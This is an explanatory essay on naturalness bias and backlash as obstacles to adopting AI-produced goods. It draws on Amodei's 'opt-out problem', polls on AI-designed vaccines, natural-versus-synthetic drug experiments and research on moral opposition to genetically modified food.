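# Naturalness bias, backlash and the adoption of goods made by AI

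## The claim that aversion could hold back AI's benefits

Many people prefer what is natural, or what a person made, even when an artificial product is as good or better. Researchers call it naturalness bias when someone prefers a natural item that is no better on the qualities that person cares about. This preference has affected how people respond to vaccines, genetically modified food and meat grown from animal cells. It may affect many more things as AI systems design drugs, compose music and give medical advice. An AI-produced good is a product or service that an AI system designed, made or delivers, wholly or in large part.

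A coronavirus vaccine from the University of Cambridge is one such good. It is the first vaccine to reach a human trial with an active component that came entirely from computer simulation, though that early trial tested safety, not protection. In June 2026, just after news of the trial, Echo Group asked 188 American adults whether they would take an AI-designed vaccine that had passed all its safety trials (*AI Vaccine Trust Gap*, 2026). 33% said yes, 33% were not sure and 23% said no, they preferred traditionally developed vaccines. The poll shows that some people would refuse, but the sample was not representative and Echo Group sells this kind of polling, so the 23% is not a reliable estimate for the country.

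The worry is that many refusals of this kind could together hold back AI's benefits. AI could produce things that lengthen or improve lives, and people could decline them or vote to stop others from having them.

### The opt-out problem

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei called the worry that aversion could hold back AI's benefits the "opt-out problem". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and his essay sketches what the world might gain from very capable AI. He predicts that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He lists human behaviour among the things that could slow this progress, along with the speed at which cells grow and the shortage of good data. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that work but have had less effect because of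 regulation or misplaced fear.

The opt-out problem is that some individuals, in rich and poor countries alike, would turn down benefits that AI makes possible, as the anti-vaccine movement turns down vaccines. Amodei also mentions the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He fears a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. They would then fall further behind everyone else, possibly becoming a "dystopian underclass". He does not think it ethical to coerce anyone, so he favors persuading people by improving public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help.

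He is still fairly hopeful, and suspects that opting out will "peter out over time". He writes that anti-technology movements have historically been "more bark than bite", and that most people eventually adopt a technology when the choice is their own. The technologies that stall tend to be ones that societies decide on collectively, such as nuclear power.

The essay gives no figures or timescale for that guess, and its comparison with vaccines is not encouraging at the moment. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is more than fifty years old, yet coverage among American kindergartners fell to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year, according to *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The national target is 95%. The country had a record 48 measles outbreaks in 2025. Some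 of the fall in coverage may have causes other than refusal, but aversion to the vaccine does not seem to have faded by itself in all that time.

In a reply to the essay, North (2025) pointed out that a person might reasonably opt out of AI's effects on social media and opt in to its health benefits. Refusing an AI product is a loss only if the product is worth having, and the comparison with vaccines assumes that it is.

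In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI models. But for the things that AI helps to make, especially new drugs, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss serious risks. By then AI also faced a backlash, meaning organised opposition that seeks to restrict, label or ban a product for everyone. In September, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), from the news site Axios, described AI companies' worst case as both American parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. The companies had already seen how fast opinion could turn from the hostility to data centres. Amodei thinks that hostility is largely an outlet for economic anxiety. If he is right, a backlash could delay an AI-designed drug even if nobody involved cares whether the drug is natural.

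### The argument in five premises

Amodei's passage on opting out is one paragraph long and leaves most of the steps unstated. Written out, the argument that aversion could cost people much of what AI offers has five premises:

1. Many people prefer natural or human-made things beyond what differences in risk and quality justify.
2. The preference survives real choices, where money or health is at stake.
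3. It extends to AI-produced goods.
4. It lowers the use of those goods, or produces bans on them.
5. Nobody can overcome it cheaply and soon.

Aversion to goods made by AI is a bias only when it goes "beyond what differences in risk and quality justify". Someone who declines a new vaccine that has been through only one early safety trial is being careful, and there is nothing to correct. Amodei rejects the view, common in his industry, that public worry about AI is a marketing problem. He writes that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real. To show bias, one has to find someone who knows that the evidence of safety and benefit is good and is still reluctant.

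The preference probably extends to some AI-produced goods more than to others. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) summarises a Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were comfortable with AI helping to develop medicines, and some 74% said it should play a role in weather forecasting. But 66% said it should not judge whether two people could fall in love, and most wanted it kept out of religion and creative work. In these answers, the aversion is weaker for new medicines, where lives are at stake, than for love, religion or creative work. However, AI "helping" to develop a drug leaves scientists in charge, so these answers may not apply to a vaccine that people think of as made by AI.

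The conclusion could hold even if one of the premises is false. Suppose shoppers drop their objections as soon as the artificial product is cheaper. Those same shoppers could still vote for a ban, since they give up nothing at the ballot box by supporting it, and an organised minority could persuade a legislature to pass one. Amodei's contrast between individual and collective decisions allows for this, so evidence of healthy sales is only partly reassuring.

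### Where the loss can happen

People can lose a good at four stages, and someone different decides at each.

During development, a company or funder decides whether to build a product. An investor who expects customers to refuse it or a legislature to restrict it may put the money elsewhere. Amodei notes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits directly and also discourage innovation indirectly. The benefits lost when a product is never built are the hardest to measure, because there is no product to study.

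Regulators and legislatures control approval. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce so many candidates that they overload it. Very little of that delay comes from aversion to goods made by AI. He attributes it partly to the agencies' assumption that candidates often fail and often have serious safety problems. An estimate of how much aversion holds back AI's benefits should therefore count only the time that public hostility adds to the process.

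The person who chooses a product is often not the person who benefits from it, as when a doctor picks a drug or a hospital buys software. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI in 2024, although 60% of Americans had said in 2023 that they would be uncomfortable with a provider who relied on AI in their care. The fastest-growing uses included billing and scheduling, which few patients would think to object to. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and many respondents were unsure whether their own care involved AI. Patients cannot refuse AI they do not know about, but respondents also said that they want to know. If a rule required disclosure, many patients who now accept AI unknowingly would decide for themselves whether to accept it.

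The last stage is continued use. A patient can stop taking a drug, and a reader can stop reading a writer after learning that it is a machine. Vaccines are especially vulnerable at this stage because each new set of parents has to accept them, so coverage can fall decades after approval.

### What people say and what they choose

Much of the evidence about AI-produced goods consists of people's answers to questions. What people say they would choose, which economists call stated preference, can differ greatly from what they actually choose when money or health is at stake, which economists call revealed preference.

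Genetically modified food in France illustrates how opposition to a product can be more common than refusal to buy it. Ruffieux reported in *Consumers behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food* that 89% of the French public opposed having genetically modified organisms in food. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) then described an experiment with a demographically representative group of French consumers in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* Only 35% were unwilling to buy such products, while 42% would buy them if the price was low enough and 23% were indifferent or preferred them. Part of the gap arises because the studies asked different questions, since a person can think the food supply would be better without modified crops and still buy the cheaper biscuits. But 35% is a substantial share, and those people refused even in an experiment designed to measure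 what they would pay.

The experiment measured willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something or to avoid it. For example, a shopper who would pay up to $5 for a natural product and up to $3 for an otherwise identical artificial one has an aversion worth $2. She buys the artificial version once it is more than $2 cheaper. The 42% in France also switched at some discount, but for the 35%, no discount offered was large enough. If AI makes goods much cheaper, shoppers like her will buy them even if they still prefer natural ones.

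People usually say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, an error economists call hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, cite statistical summaries of earlier studies that estimate stated amounts at 1.2 to 3.13 times real ones. At the upper end, people who say they would pay $30 actually pay about $10. The gap depends heavily on the subject, with choice experiments often finding a negligible gap for health but regularly finding a significant one for consumer goods and transport. Haghani and colleagues also describe a pair of experiments that found a significant gap for donations to a wildlife campaign and none for an ordinary voucher. The researchers who ran them suggested that people overstate what they would pay when the answer makes them look good. If choosing natural food or human-made art is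 partly a way of being a good person, surveys should exaggerate how much people will pay for it.

Surveys can also make aversion look weaker than it is. The experiment in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* asked people how much they would pay to avoid eating unpleasant foods, first hypothetically and then with binding bids. The binding bids were higher. People may underrate their disgust until they face the food itself, so calm survey answers about cultivated meat or an AI-designed injection could understate how reluctant people will be when offered the real thing.

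For AI in medicine, the evidence so far is an awkward mixture of the two kinds. In a national poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026, the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, and that 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. If both figures are shares of all respondents, at least 9% had used AI this way without being open to it in their care. The second figure may cover only people who use AI, in which case the overlap could be smaller. The poll also relied on people's reports of their behaviour rather than observations of it, and a free chatbot that a person consults in private is a different good from an AI system that a hospital has chosen.

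### Counting the loss

A simple calculation can help compare the losses from refusal and prohibition. The yearly loss is the number of people who could use a product, times each user's annual benefit, times the share who go without. Multiplying by the number of years gives the total loss.

If a hypothetical product saved 100 lives a year for every million users, and 10 million people could use it, full use would save 1,000 lives a year.

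| Invented case | Share going without | Years | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady refusal | 20% | 20 | 4,000 |
| Refusal that fades evenly to nothing | 20%, falling to 0% | 20 | 2,000 |
| Ban, then full use | 100% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Product abandoned in development | 100% | 20 | 20,000 |

A five-year ban causes 5,000 deaths, as many as 25 years of refusal by a fifth of the population. If the refusers are typical of the population, 4,000 of the deaths under the ban are among people who would gladly have used the product. When there is no ban, the deaths from refusal are all among the refusers, at least if the product protects only its user.

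The ranking depends on the assumed refusal rate. At 50%, twenty years of refusal would lead to 10,000 deaths, twice as many as the ban. The second row also shows how much the number of deaths depends on what "over time" means in Amodei's claim. Refusal that declines evenly to zero over twenty years would still lead to half as many deaths as refusal that stays constant throughout.

The example leaves out several factors that could change the totals substantially. It should count only the gain over the next best option, so if an older product already saves 90 of those 100 lives, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth. For a contagious disease, the loss from refusal is larger than the formula gives, because people who skip a vaccine also expose others. The arithmetic also assumes that the product works and is safe, which nobody knows before testing. The five-year ban would save lives if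 the product did more harm than good.

For much of what AI will produce, such as novels, willingness to pay is also a better measure of benefit than lives saved. A reader who pays extra for a human author may be getting exactly what she wants. The loss is clearer for readers who would have bought an AI-written novel but can't, because it was banned or because a publisher feared a ban.

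## Naturalness bias: what it is and how it is measured

The argument's first premise is that many people prefer natural things more strongly than differences in risk and quality justify. Some of the clearest evidence comes from psychologists who offer people a choice between a natural drug and a synthetic one. Large majorities choose the natural drug, though the size of the majority depends a good deal on how the psychologists ask.

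### What people mean by "natural"

The word "natural" has no settled legal meaning in the United States. In November 2015 the Food and Drug Administration asked the public whether and how to define it. Six weeks later the agency extended the deadline because so many people had replied, as Cheng and Mukhopadhyay (2024) recount in *An Aversion to Intervention*.

People could judge how natural a thing is by its origin (a field or a laboratory), its process (what people did to it) or its content (what is in it now). The psychologist Paul Rozin compared process with content in *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005). American college students and adults from Philadelphia's jury pool rated how natural things were before and after operations such as freezing, mixing, domestication and genetic engineering. Process affected the ratings more than content did. Inserting a gene from another species lowered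 them the most, although it leaves almost all of the organism's own genes unchanged. Domestication lowered them much less, although it changes genes and appearance in major ways.

Adding something to a product also seems to make it less natural in people's eyes than taking something away. Scott and Rozin (2017) note in *Are additives unnatural?* that people see milk with all its fat removed as more natural than milk with a little natural vitamin D added, even though removing the fat changes the milk far more. In another of Rozin's experiments, which Cheng and Mukhopadhyay summarise, people saw water as less natural after minerals had been added and then removed, although its content was the same as before.

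Rozin attributes part of this to contagion, the intuition that even brief contact with something unnatural taints a thing. Sydney Scott, a marketing researcher who often works with him, makes a similar point about genetically engineered food in WashU's *How morals influence food, health decisions* (2026). Scott says many people regard nature as sacred and treat the slightest contact with anything else as contamination.

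A synthetic vitamin therefore won't seem natural to people just because it is chemically identical to the one in soybeans. People might likewise regard a molecule that an AI system designed as artificial even if some plant already produces it, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments involved AI.

### Instrumental and ideational reasons

A shopper who buys natural vitamins because she thinks they are safer has an instrumental reason, meaning she likes natural things for their effects. If she would still want them after learning that they are no safer and no better in any other way, she also has an ideational reason, meaning she likes natural things for their own sake. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, quote Rozin's description of natural things as "more moral, more aesthetic, or simply right". Good safety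 data on synthetic vitamins could win over someone whose reasons are instrumental, but would be irrelevant to someone whose reasons are ideational.

In 2004 Rozin and colleagues tried to separate instrumental and ideational reasons for preferring natural goods by removing the instrumental ones. They told people that a natural apple and a commercially grown one tasted the same, were equally healthy and were chemically identical. According to Cheng and Mukhopadhyay, the preference for the natural apple was as strong as before. Rozin's group therefore suspected that much of the preference was ideational.

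That inference only works if people believe the experimenter. Meng Li and Gretchen Chapman found in 2012 that most Americans in their sample did not believe the natural and artificial products were identical, as Rozin, Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* (2024). Most also thought natural food was tastier, safer, healthier and better for the environment. Someone with these beliefs is unlikely to drop them after reading one sentence in a questionnaire. She may choose the "identical" natural apple because she still thinks it is healthier.

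Such beliefs are common, and some are false. Rozin and colleagues asked 301 American adults 24 questions about how good nature is to people, and 85% scored on the favourable side of neutral. Participants estimated on average that 61% of deaths have natural causes, while the researchers put the true figure at about 92%. Those who had been through a natural disaster, or whose friends or family had, viewed nature no less favourably than everyone else. However, only 25% of participants agreed that natural medicines are usually more effective than artificial ones.

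Some direct evidence also points to an ideational reason. Cheng and Mukhopadhyay combined data from 41 countries with surveys and experiments on individuals. They found that people who believe strongly in hard work, thrift and self-reliance prefer natural health care more strongly. They argue that such people dislike outside intervention in general, and that a natural remedy represents less of it. Better safety data would not change that attitude.

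### The drug-choice experiments

Meier and Lappas (2016) ran five studies with 1,223 participants for *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity*. Participants imagined having a medical condition and choosing between a natural, plant-derived drug and a synthetic one. In the version of the scenario that later studies use, scientists have studied each drug for 20 years, and each works in 85% of users and causes serious side effects in 0.5%. The drugs differ only in whether their ingredients occur in nature.

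When the two drugs were equally safe and effective, about 79% of participants chose the natural one. They also rated it as safer, contrary to what they had just read, and those who saw a bigger safety advantage were more likely to choose it. In another study, about 65% chose the natural drug for high blood pressure, whether the condition was mild or severe.

Meier and Lappas then described the natural drug as less safe than the synthetic drug in one study and as less effective in another. About 20% of participants still chose it.

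All of these choices were imaginary, so Meier, Dillard and colleagues (2019) gave people a real choice in *A Behavioral Confirmation and Reduction of the Natural versus Synthetic Drug Bias*. After a supposed personality study, they thanked participants with a free pain reliever, either natural or synthetic. About 86% of 109 people chose the natural one in the first study, and about 93% of 100 people did in the second. (Two further studies found that a reasoned appeal weakened the preference.)

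*People overwhelmingly choose "natural" products, from chocolate to drugs* (Dolan, 2024) describes later studies in which Meier and other colleagues offered choices that seemed riskier. They invited 52 students to test a blood-clotting drug, which a research assistant would supposedly deliver by finger prick. Of those who agreed, 73% chose the natural version. Among students who volunteered to taste chocolate that might upset their stomachs, 84% chose the one with natural cocoa. In another study, 84% of 174 students chose a natural performance-enhancing drink over a synthetic one, though both were water. The preference was weakest for stickers, but 66% of 200 people on and around a university campus still chose the one with natural ink, even though the ink was unlikely to affect their health.

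The real choices make it hard to dismiss the preference as something people express only in surveys. But nobody had to pay extra for the natural version or accept a worse product to get it, so the choice of a free painkiller shows which version a person prefers but not how strongly.

### How the question changes the answer

Most of these experiments made people pick one of the two drugs, so even participants with no preference had to choose. *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* compares that method with one that lets people say they have no preference. When they had to choose, 79.2% of 101 physicians and 87.5% of 104 other people picked the natural drug, even though the physicians, on average, rated the two drugs as equally safe.

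A second group answered on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no preference and 7 meant a moderate preference for the natural drug. Non-physicians averaged 6.91 and physicians 5.41. When physicians chose for a patient, their average was 5.15, which was not reliably different from no preference. Most of the physicians in the 79% therefore seem to have been breaking a tie. Only 105 of the 1,526 physicians the researchers emailed for the first study replied, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole profession. But an older survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists found a similar pattern. Given a natural and a human-made hormone therapy with identical descriptions, 31% preferred the natural one, 3% preferred the human-made one and 66% had no preference.

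The general public cares more about whether a drug is natural. In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight gave 1,000 American adults a similar choice for *Natural or synthetic*, with the option of stating no preference. Of all respondents, 58% preferred the natural drug (36% strongly), 17% preferred the synthetic one and 25% had no preference.

If Verasight had forced the undecided quarter to choose and they had split evenly, about 70% of the sample would have chosen the natural drug. If they had all chosen it, the share would have been 83%. A forced-choice result of 79% could therefore come from a population in which only 58% have that preference. The samples and wording differ, so the comparison is rough, but 58% is probably a better estimate of how many Americans prefer natural drugs.

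Showing people both drugs at once also makes the preference look stronger. Ji, Lappas and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Naturalness Bias Influences Drug and Vaccine Decisions across Cultures*. When shown both drugs, 90.4% of Americans and 85.5% of Chinese students chose the natural one. Other participants saw only one drug and rated how likely they were to take it on a scale from 1 to 9.

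| Participants who saw one drug | Likelihood of taking the natural drug | Likelihood of taking the synthetic drug |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 7.45 | 6.67 |
| Canadians | 7.54 | 7.13 |
| Chinese | 6.57 | 6.41 |

The gap was statistically reliable only for the Americans, and even they were fairly likely to take the synthetic drug when it was the only one offered. Doctors often recommend a single drug, which the patient either takes or refuses. If an AI-designed medicine has no natural alternative, the ratings in the table are therefore a better guide to how many people would refuse it than the 90% share that chose the natural drug from a pair.

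### Prevention and cure

In *Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives*, Scott, Rozin and Small (2020) argue that people think natural products are safer but weaker. Because people care more about safety when preventing illness and more about strength when treating it, their preference for natural products should be stronger for prevention than for cure. This would explain why people who like natural products still take insulin and antibiotics.

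In their first study, they asked 1,004 people about nine problems, including scurvy, household mould and leaking pipes, that the same product can both prevent and fix. People preferred the natural version more strongly for prevention than for fixing the problem in all nine cases, although the difference was small. The difference was larger in a national health survey they analysed. Among Americans who used alternative therapies, 65% of those who used their main therapy for prevention or general wellness said they chose it partly because it was natural, compared with 40% of the rest.

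The second study is especially useful because participants believed they might receive what they chose. Scott and colleagues showed 800 people a page of real cold remedies, half natural and half synthetic, and told them some would get their choice for free. Seventy-three percent chose a natural product to prevent a cold, and 55% chose one to treat a cold.

Participants could also ask to see only natural products before they chose. Of those who wanted to treat a cold, 37% did so, which meant their final choice had to be natural. Another 18% chose a natural treatment after looking at the full range, which is about 29% of the 63% who saw it. The same calculation for prevention gives 50%. In this study, a large minority wanted only natural products, while the other participants were evenly split when preventing a cold and mostly chose synthetic products when treating one.

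Scott and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the usual beliefs. When they described the natural drug as stronger and riskier than the synthetic one, people preferred it more for curing a disease than for preventing one. This is good evidence that beliefs about safety and strength cause the difference between prevention and cure. It also suggests that naturalness bias will create more resistance to preventive products, such as vaccines, than to treatments for people who are already ill.

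### Physical and psychological symptoms

In *Plants vs. Pills*, Li reports four experiments and an archival study in which people preferred natural drugs more strongly for psychological symptoms than for physical ones. Li argues that people see their psychological traits as part of their true self, and think that a synthetic drug is more likely to alter it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Li writes that the difference remained after accounting for the possibilities that people worry more about side effects when treating psychological symptoms, or regard psychological problems as less serious.

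Cheng and Mukhopadhyay class a patient's fear of becoming a different person as an instrumental reason, since it concerns what the drug does to the patient. It is unusual, though, because an ordinary drug trial would not settle it. A trial can count relapses and side effects, but the patient may want to know something that neither measures.

### When the preference is an error

Suppose a person values naturalness by an amount *v*, and the natural drug is worse than the synthetic one by an amount *L*, in the same units. She chooses the natural drug when *v* is greater than *L*. If the drugs are equally good, *L* is zero and even the smallest preference for naturalness decides her choice. So the 79% who chose the natural drug in Meier and Lappas's equal-drug studies include people who barely care about naturalness, and none of them lost anything by their choice.

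Choosing a natural drug even when it is worse is stronger evidence, because *v* must then outweigh a loss of safety or effectiveness. The fall from 79% to about 20% suggests that most people who lean towards natural drugs would not give up much to get one. The shopper in the earlier example, who bought the artificial product once it was more than $2 cheaper, behaves the same way.

Scott and colleagues' experiment with reversed beliefs gives a rough estimate of the effect of the word "natural" by itself. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer synthetic) to 7 (strongly prefer natural), with 4 meaning indifferent. Averaging the two conditions in which the drugs differed in strength and risk roughly cancels out the effect of those differences, leaving the effect of the word.

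| Purpose | No details about the drugs | Natural drug weaker but safer | Natural drug stronger but riskier | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5.27 | 5.58 | 3.39 | 4.5 |
| Cure | 4.89 | 4.48 | 3.85 | 4.2 |

When people choosing a preventive drug had no details of the drugs' strength and risk, their preference for the natural one was 1.27 points above indifference. With details, the word "natural" was worth only about half a point. For a cure, the figure fell from 0.89 points to less than 0.2. The estimates with details assume that a given strength or risk matters equally to people whichever drug has it. Participants' own ratings of the drugs' risk and strength closely followed the descriptions, so disbelief in the descriptions probably does not explain the result. Many people seem to rely on naturalness when they have little else to go on, and much less when the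 drugs clearly differ.

Used that way, the preference can be a sensible rule of thumb. People have used some plants for centuries, while a new synthetic compound could have long-term risks that nobody has discovered. If two drugs look equally good, a patient loses nothing by picking the one that seems less likely to have such risks.

But long use is a poor test for rare or slow harms. If a remedy seriously injures 0.5% of its users, a healer who treats 100 people will probably see one such injury or none, and may well blame it on the illness. Scientists who have studied a drug for 20 years are much more likely to notice the harm. The worry about undiscovered risks also applies as much to a newly discovered plant extract as to a new synthetic drug, because both are new.

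American regulation weakens the rule further. Companies often sell natural products as dietary supplements, and they do not have to show the FDA that a supplement is safe or effective before selling it. Scott and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that supplements cause 50,000 adverse health events a year. They give no comparable figure for synthetic drugs, so the estimate cannot establish which kind is more dangerous, but it is a good reason not to assume that a natural product is harmless.

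Another defence is that naturalness is a legitimate thing to value. But if naturalness counted as one of the qualities the chooser cares about, almost nobody could have naturalness bias as researchers define it. A fairer test is to look at the person's reason. Someone who takes a natural drug because she wrongly believes it is safer has made a mistake by her own standards, while someone who knows it is less safe and wants it anyway has accepted more risk for something she values. Scott and colleagues think that errors are most likely to lie in people's beliefs about safety, which suggests that the first case is common.

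By this test, even the 20% who chose the worse drug were not all in error. Some of them may have been paying little attention. In Rozin and colleagues' survey, 36 of 301 people did not disagree that a plastic toy gun is natural. If a tenth of Meier and Lappas's participants had clicked at random, half of those would have picked the worse drug by accident, accounting for 5 of the 20 percentage points.

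Others may not have believed the safety and effectiveness figures. *The naturalness bias*, a February 2026 review (Meier, Dillard and Lappas, 2026), suggests that people with a stronger bias may also be more sceptical of science. This link is still a proposal, and even a firm correlation would not show which causes which. Meier, Dillard and Lappas also think the bias could spread in the current political climate, in the United States and elsewhere. If they are right about scepticism, some people who chose the "less safe" drug did not think it was less safe, and another favourable trial of the synthetic drug would do little to persuade them.

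## Moral opposition to genetically modified food

Most people in the drug experiments gave up the natural option when it was clearly worse, but opponents of genetically modified food often say that nothing would change their minds. Scientists make this food by altering an organism's genes directly, sometimes by inserting a gene from another species. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) describes a scientific consensus that modified crops are no more dangerous than conventionally bred ones. It cites a survey in which 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought the food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This gap was larger than for any other issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution.

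Scott, Inbar and Rozin argue that many opponents would still object if the evidence of safety were better or the price lower.

### Moral absolutism

Moral absolutism is the belief that something should be forbidden however large its benefits and small its risks. A woman who dislikes engineered food but would buy it at a big enough discount is not an absolutist. Nor is a man who refuses it because he thinks it causes cancer, since he would stop objecting if he came to believe that it doesn't. Absolutists also object to other people eating the food, which gives them a reason to support a ban. Scott, Inbar and Rozin compare this attitude with the belief that selling human organs is wrong even if a market in organs would make people better off on average.

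In the summer of 2013, the researchers recruited an online sample that matched the American population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 people who passed two attention checks. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this". The second was that engineering should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", and the researchers classed people who agreed with it as absolutists. They excluded 56 people who contradicted themselves by agreeing with both statements. Of the remaining 803, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of opponents were absolutists.

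Participants also imagined someone eating engineered tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9.

| Group | Share of the 803 people | Average disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 36% | 2.62 |
| Opponents who were not absolutists | 19% | 4.42 |
| Absolutists | 46% | 5.48 |

Absolutists felt more disgust than other opponents did, but anger did not distinguish the two groups after the researchers controlled for disgust. For fishing that kills dolphins, which 72% of people opposed absolutely, anger predicted absolutism better than disgust did. Absolutists about engineered food also scored higher on a general test of how easily people feel disgust. Scott, Inbar and Rozin conclude that engineered food provokes a particular kind of moral objection, rooted in ideas about contamination and unnaturalness.

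Still, an average of 5.48 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so the typical absolutist felt mild disgust. Beliefs about risk also predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did. In one model, people who rated the risks one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher supported restrictions 0.55 standard deviations more strongly, compared with 0.12 for disgust. Scott, Inbar and Rozin answer that disgust can itself make a food seem dangerous. When they included this indirect effect, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.34.

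### Disgust, fear and harm

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, take the importance of perceived risk as a sign that the supposed absolutists care about harm. In their reanalysis, perceived harm explains 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' judgments as disgust does. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reject that figure. Even if it is correct, it can't settle whether these people are absolutists, because someone can believe that a thing is harmful and that it would be wrong even if it weren't. For example, people who think murder is absolutely wrong generally also think it does harm.

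Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, accept that emotion matters but think the emotion is fear. They point out that people call almost anything they dislike "disgusting", and that the 2013 survey did not measure fear. So they asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania about seven unpleasant events, such as seeing a cockroach run across the floor. The students rated how disgusting each event was in one survey, and rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out", in another. The two surveys were three weeks apart, and their order varied. Three weeks after the second survey, the students gave their views on genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem-cell research in a seemingly unrelated study.

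Students who were easily creeped out were more likely to want absolute restrictions on all these technologies. Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which are closer to what psychologists mean by disgust, were not independently linked to wanting such restrictions. Royzman and colleagues checked what 42 of the students meant by "creeped out" and found that they meant unease about a possible threat.

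The long gaps between surveys improve on the single 15-minute session of the 2013 study, in which participants could have guessed the hypothesis. But 130 students at one university cannot represent the country. In later data, Inbar and Scott still found more disgust than fear, while Royzman's group found worry and suspicion but almost no disgust. If Royzman's group is right, opposition should weaken as a food builds a long record of safe use, whereas opposition based on disgust might not weaken at all.

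### Whether absolutists mean what they say

Many of the apparent absolutists may have misunderstood the question, which required them to imagine engineered food with great benefits and minor risks. An opponent who is convinced that the food is dangerous and nearly useless may answer about the food as she believes it to be. The shoppers who preferred a natural apple to an "identical" commercial one may likewise have answered as if the two apples differed.

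Royzman and colleagues (2020), in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, ran five studies to test whether opponents are moral absolutists. Most presumed absolutists either did not understand the key question or could not validly answer it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell almost to zero. A majority of opponents were also willing to welcome engineered food when the researchers helped them imagine a world in which it was safe and useful.

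The screening could have removed some real absolutists. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene-edited crops, draws on research showing that people who find a trade-off morally repugnant may refuse to consider it. Someone who won't imagine safe engineered food may be confused or refusing on principle, and it is hard to tell which from a questionnaire. The imagined-world result is harder to dismiss, because a committed absolutist should have rejected the food in that world too.

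Scott, Inbar and Rozin had earlier tried more ordinary persuasion in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some participants rated ten arguments for genetic modification, including that it could prevent blindness and help end world hunger, before answering the absolutism questions. The rest rated the arguments afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who saw the arguments first and 35% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the sample was so small that the result is also compatible with a real fall of about 15 percentage points. Opponents found even the best arguments unpersuasive, so the study cannot show whether they would still be opposed if they believed the arguments.

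The dispute is still open. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. Among opponents, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States said the food should be prohibited regardless of risks and benefits. Those who said this were less willing than other opponents to eat it and more willing to join activism against it.

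The percentages are still based on what people say they believe, which Royzman's group distrusts. Strict absolutists are probably much rarer than these surveys suggest. But a voter who wants a ban because she cannot imagine the food being safe votes the same way as one who would want a ban even if the food were safe, and both may ignore a favourable safety study.

### What opponents know

Philip Fernbach and four colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, asked people to rate their understanding of genetically modified food and then answer true-or-false questions on science and genetics (*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, 2019). In a nationally representative American sample, people who opposed such food more strongly scored lower on the test but rated their understanding higher.

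Among people with milder views, those who thought they knew more usually did, but among the most extreme opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. The researchers found a similar pattern in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and in attitudes to gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering. They did not find it for climate change.

The test covered general science and genetics, so a critic who knows a lot about seed patents or pesticide use could still do badly on it. The study also cannot show that ignorance causes opposition, because people who already dislike a technology may pick up confident but false beliefs about it. In either case, the people who most need better information are the least likely to think they need it.

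Scott, Inbar and Rozin cite a 2013 survey in which 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. On an older quiz of four true-or-false questions, Americans averaged about 61%, when guessing would give 50%. Many people who tell pollsters they oppose engineered food may therefore have thought very little about it.

### What Americans and Europeans eat

More than 90% of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is genetically modified. Much of it feeds animals or becomes fuel, but Scott, Inbar and Rozin note that both crops are also in many packaged and prepared foods. Many opponents therefore probably eat modified food routinely, perhaps without knowing it. Americans who want to avoid it can buy organic food, but they have to care enough to look for it and pay for it.

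European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops. The only one they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015, European Union law has let member states ban the cultivation of modified crops without proving that they are risky, and more than half chose to do so for all or part of their territory. Food companies must also label any ingredient that is more than 0.9% genetically modified, even a refined oil with no detectable modified DNA.

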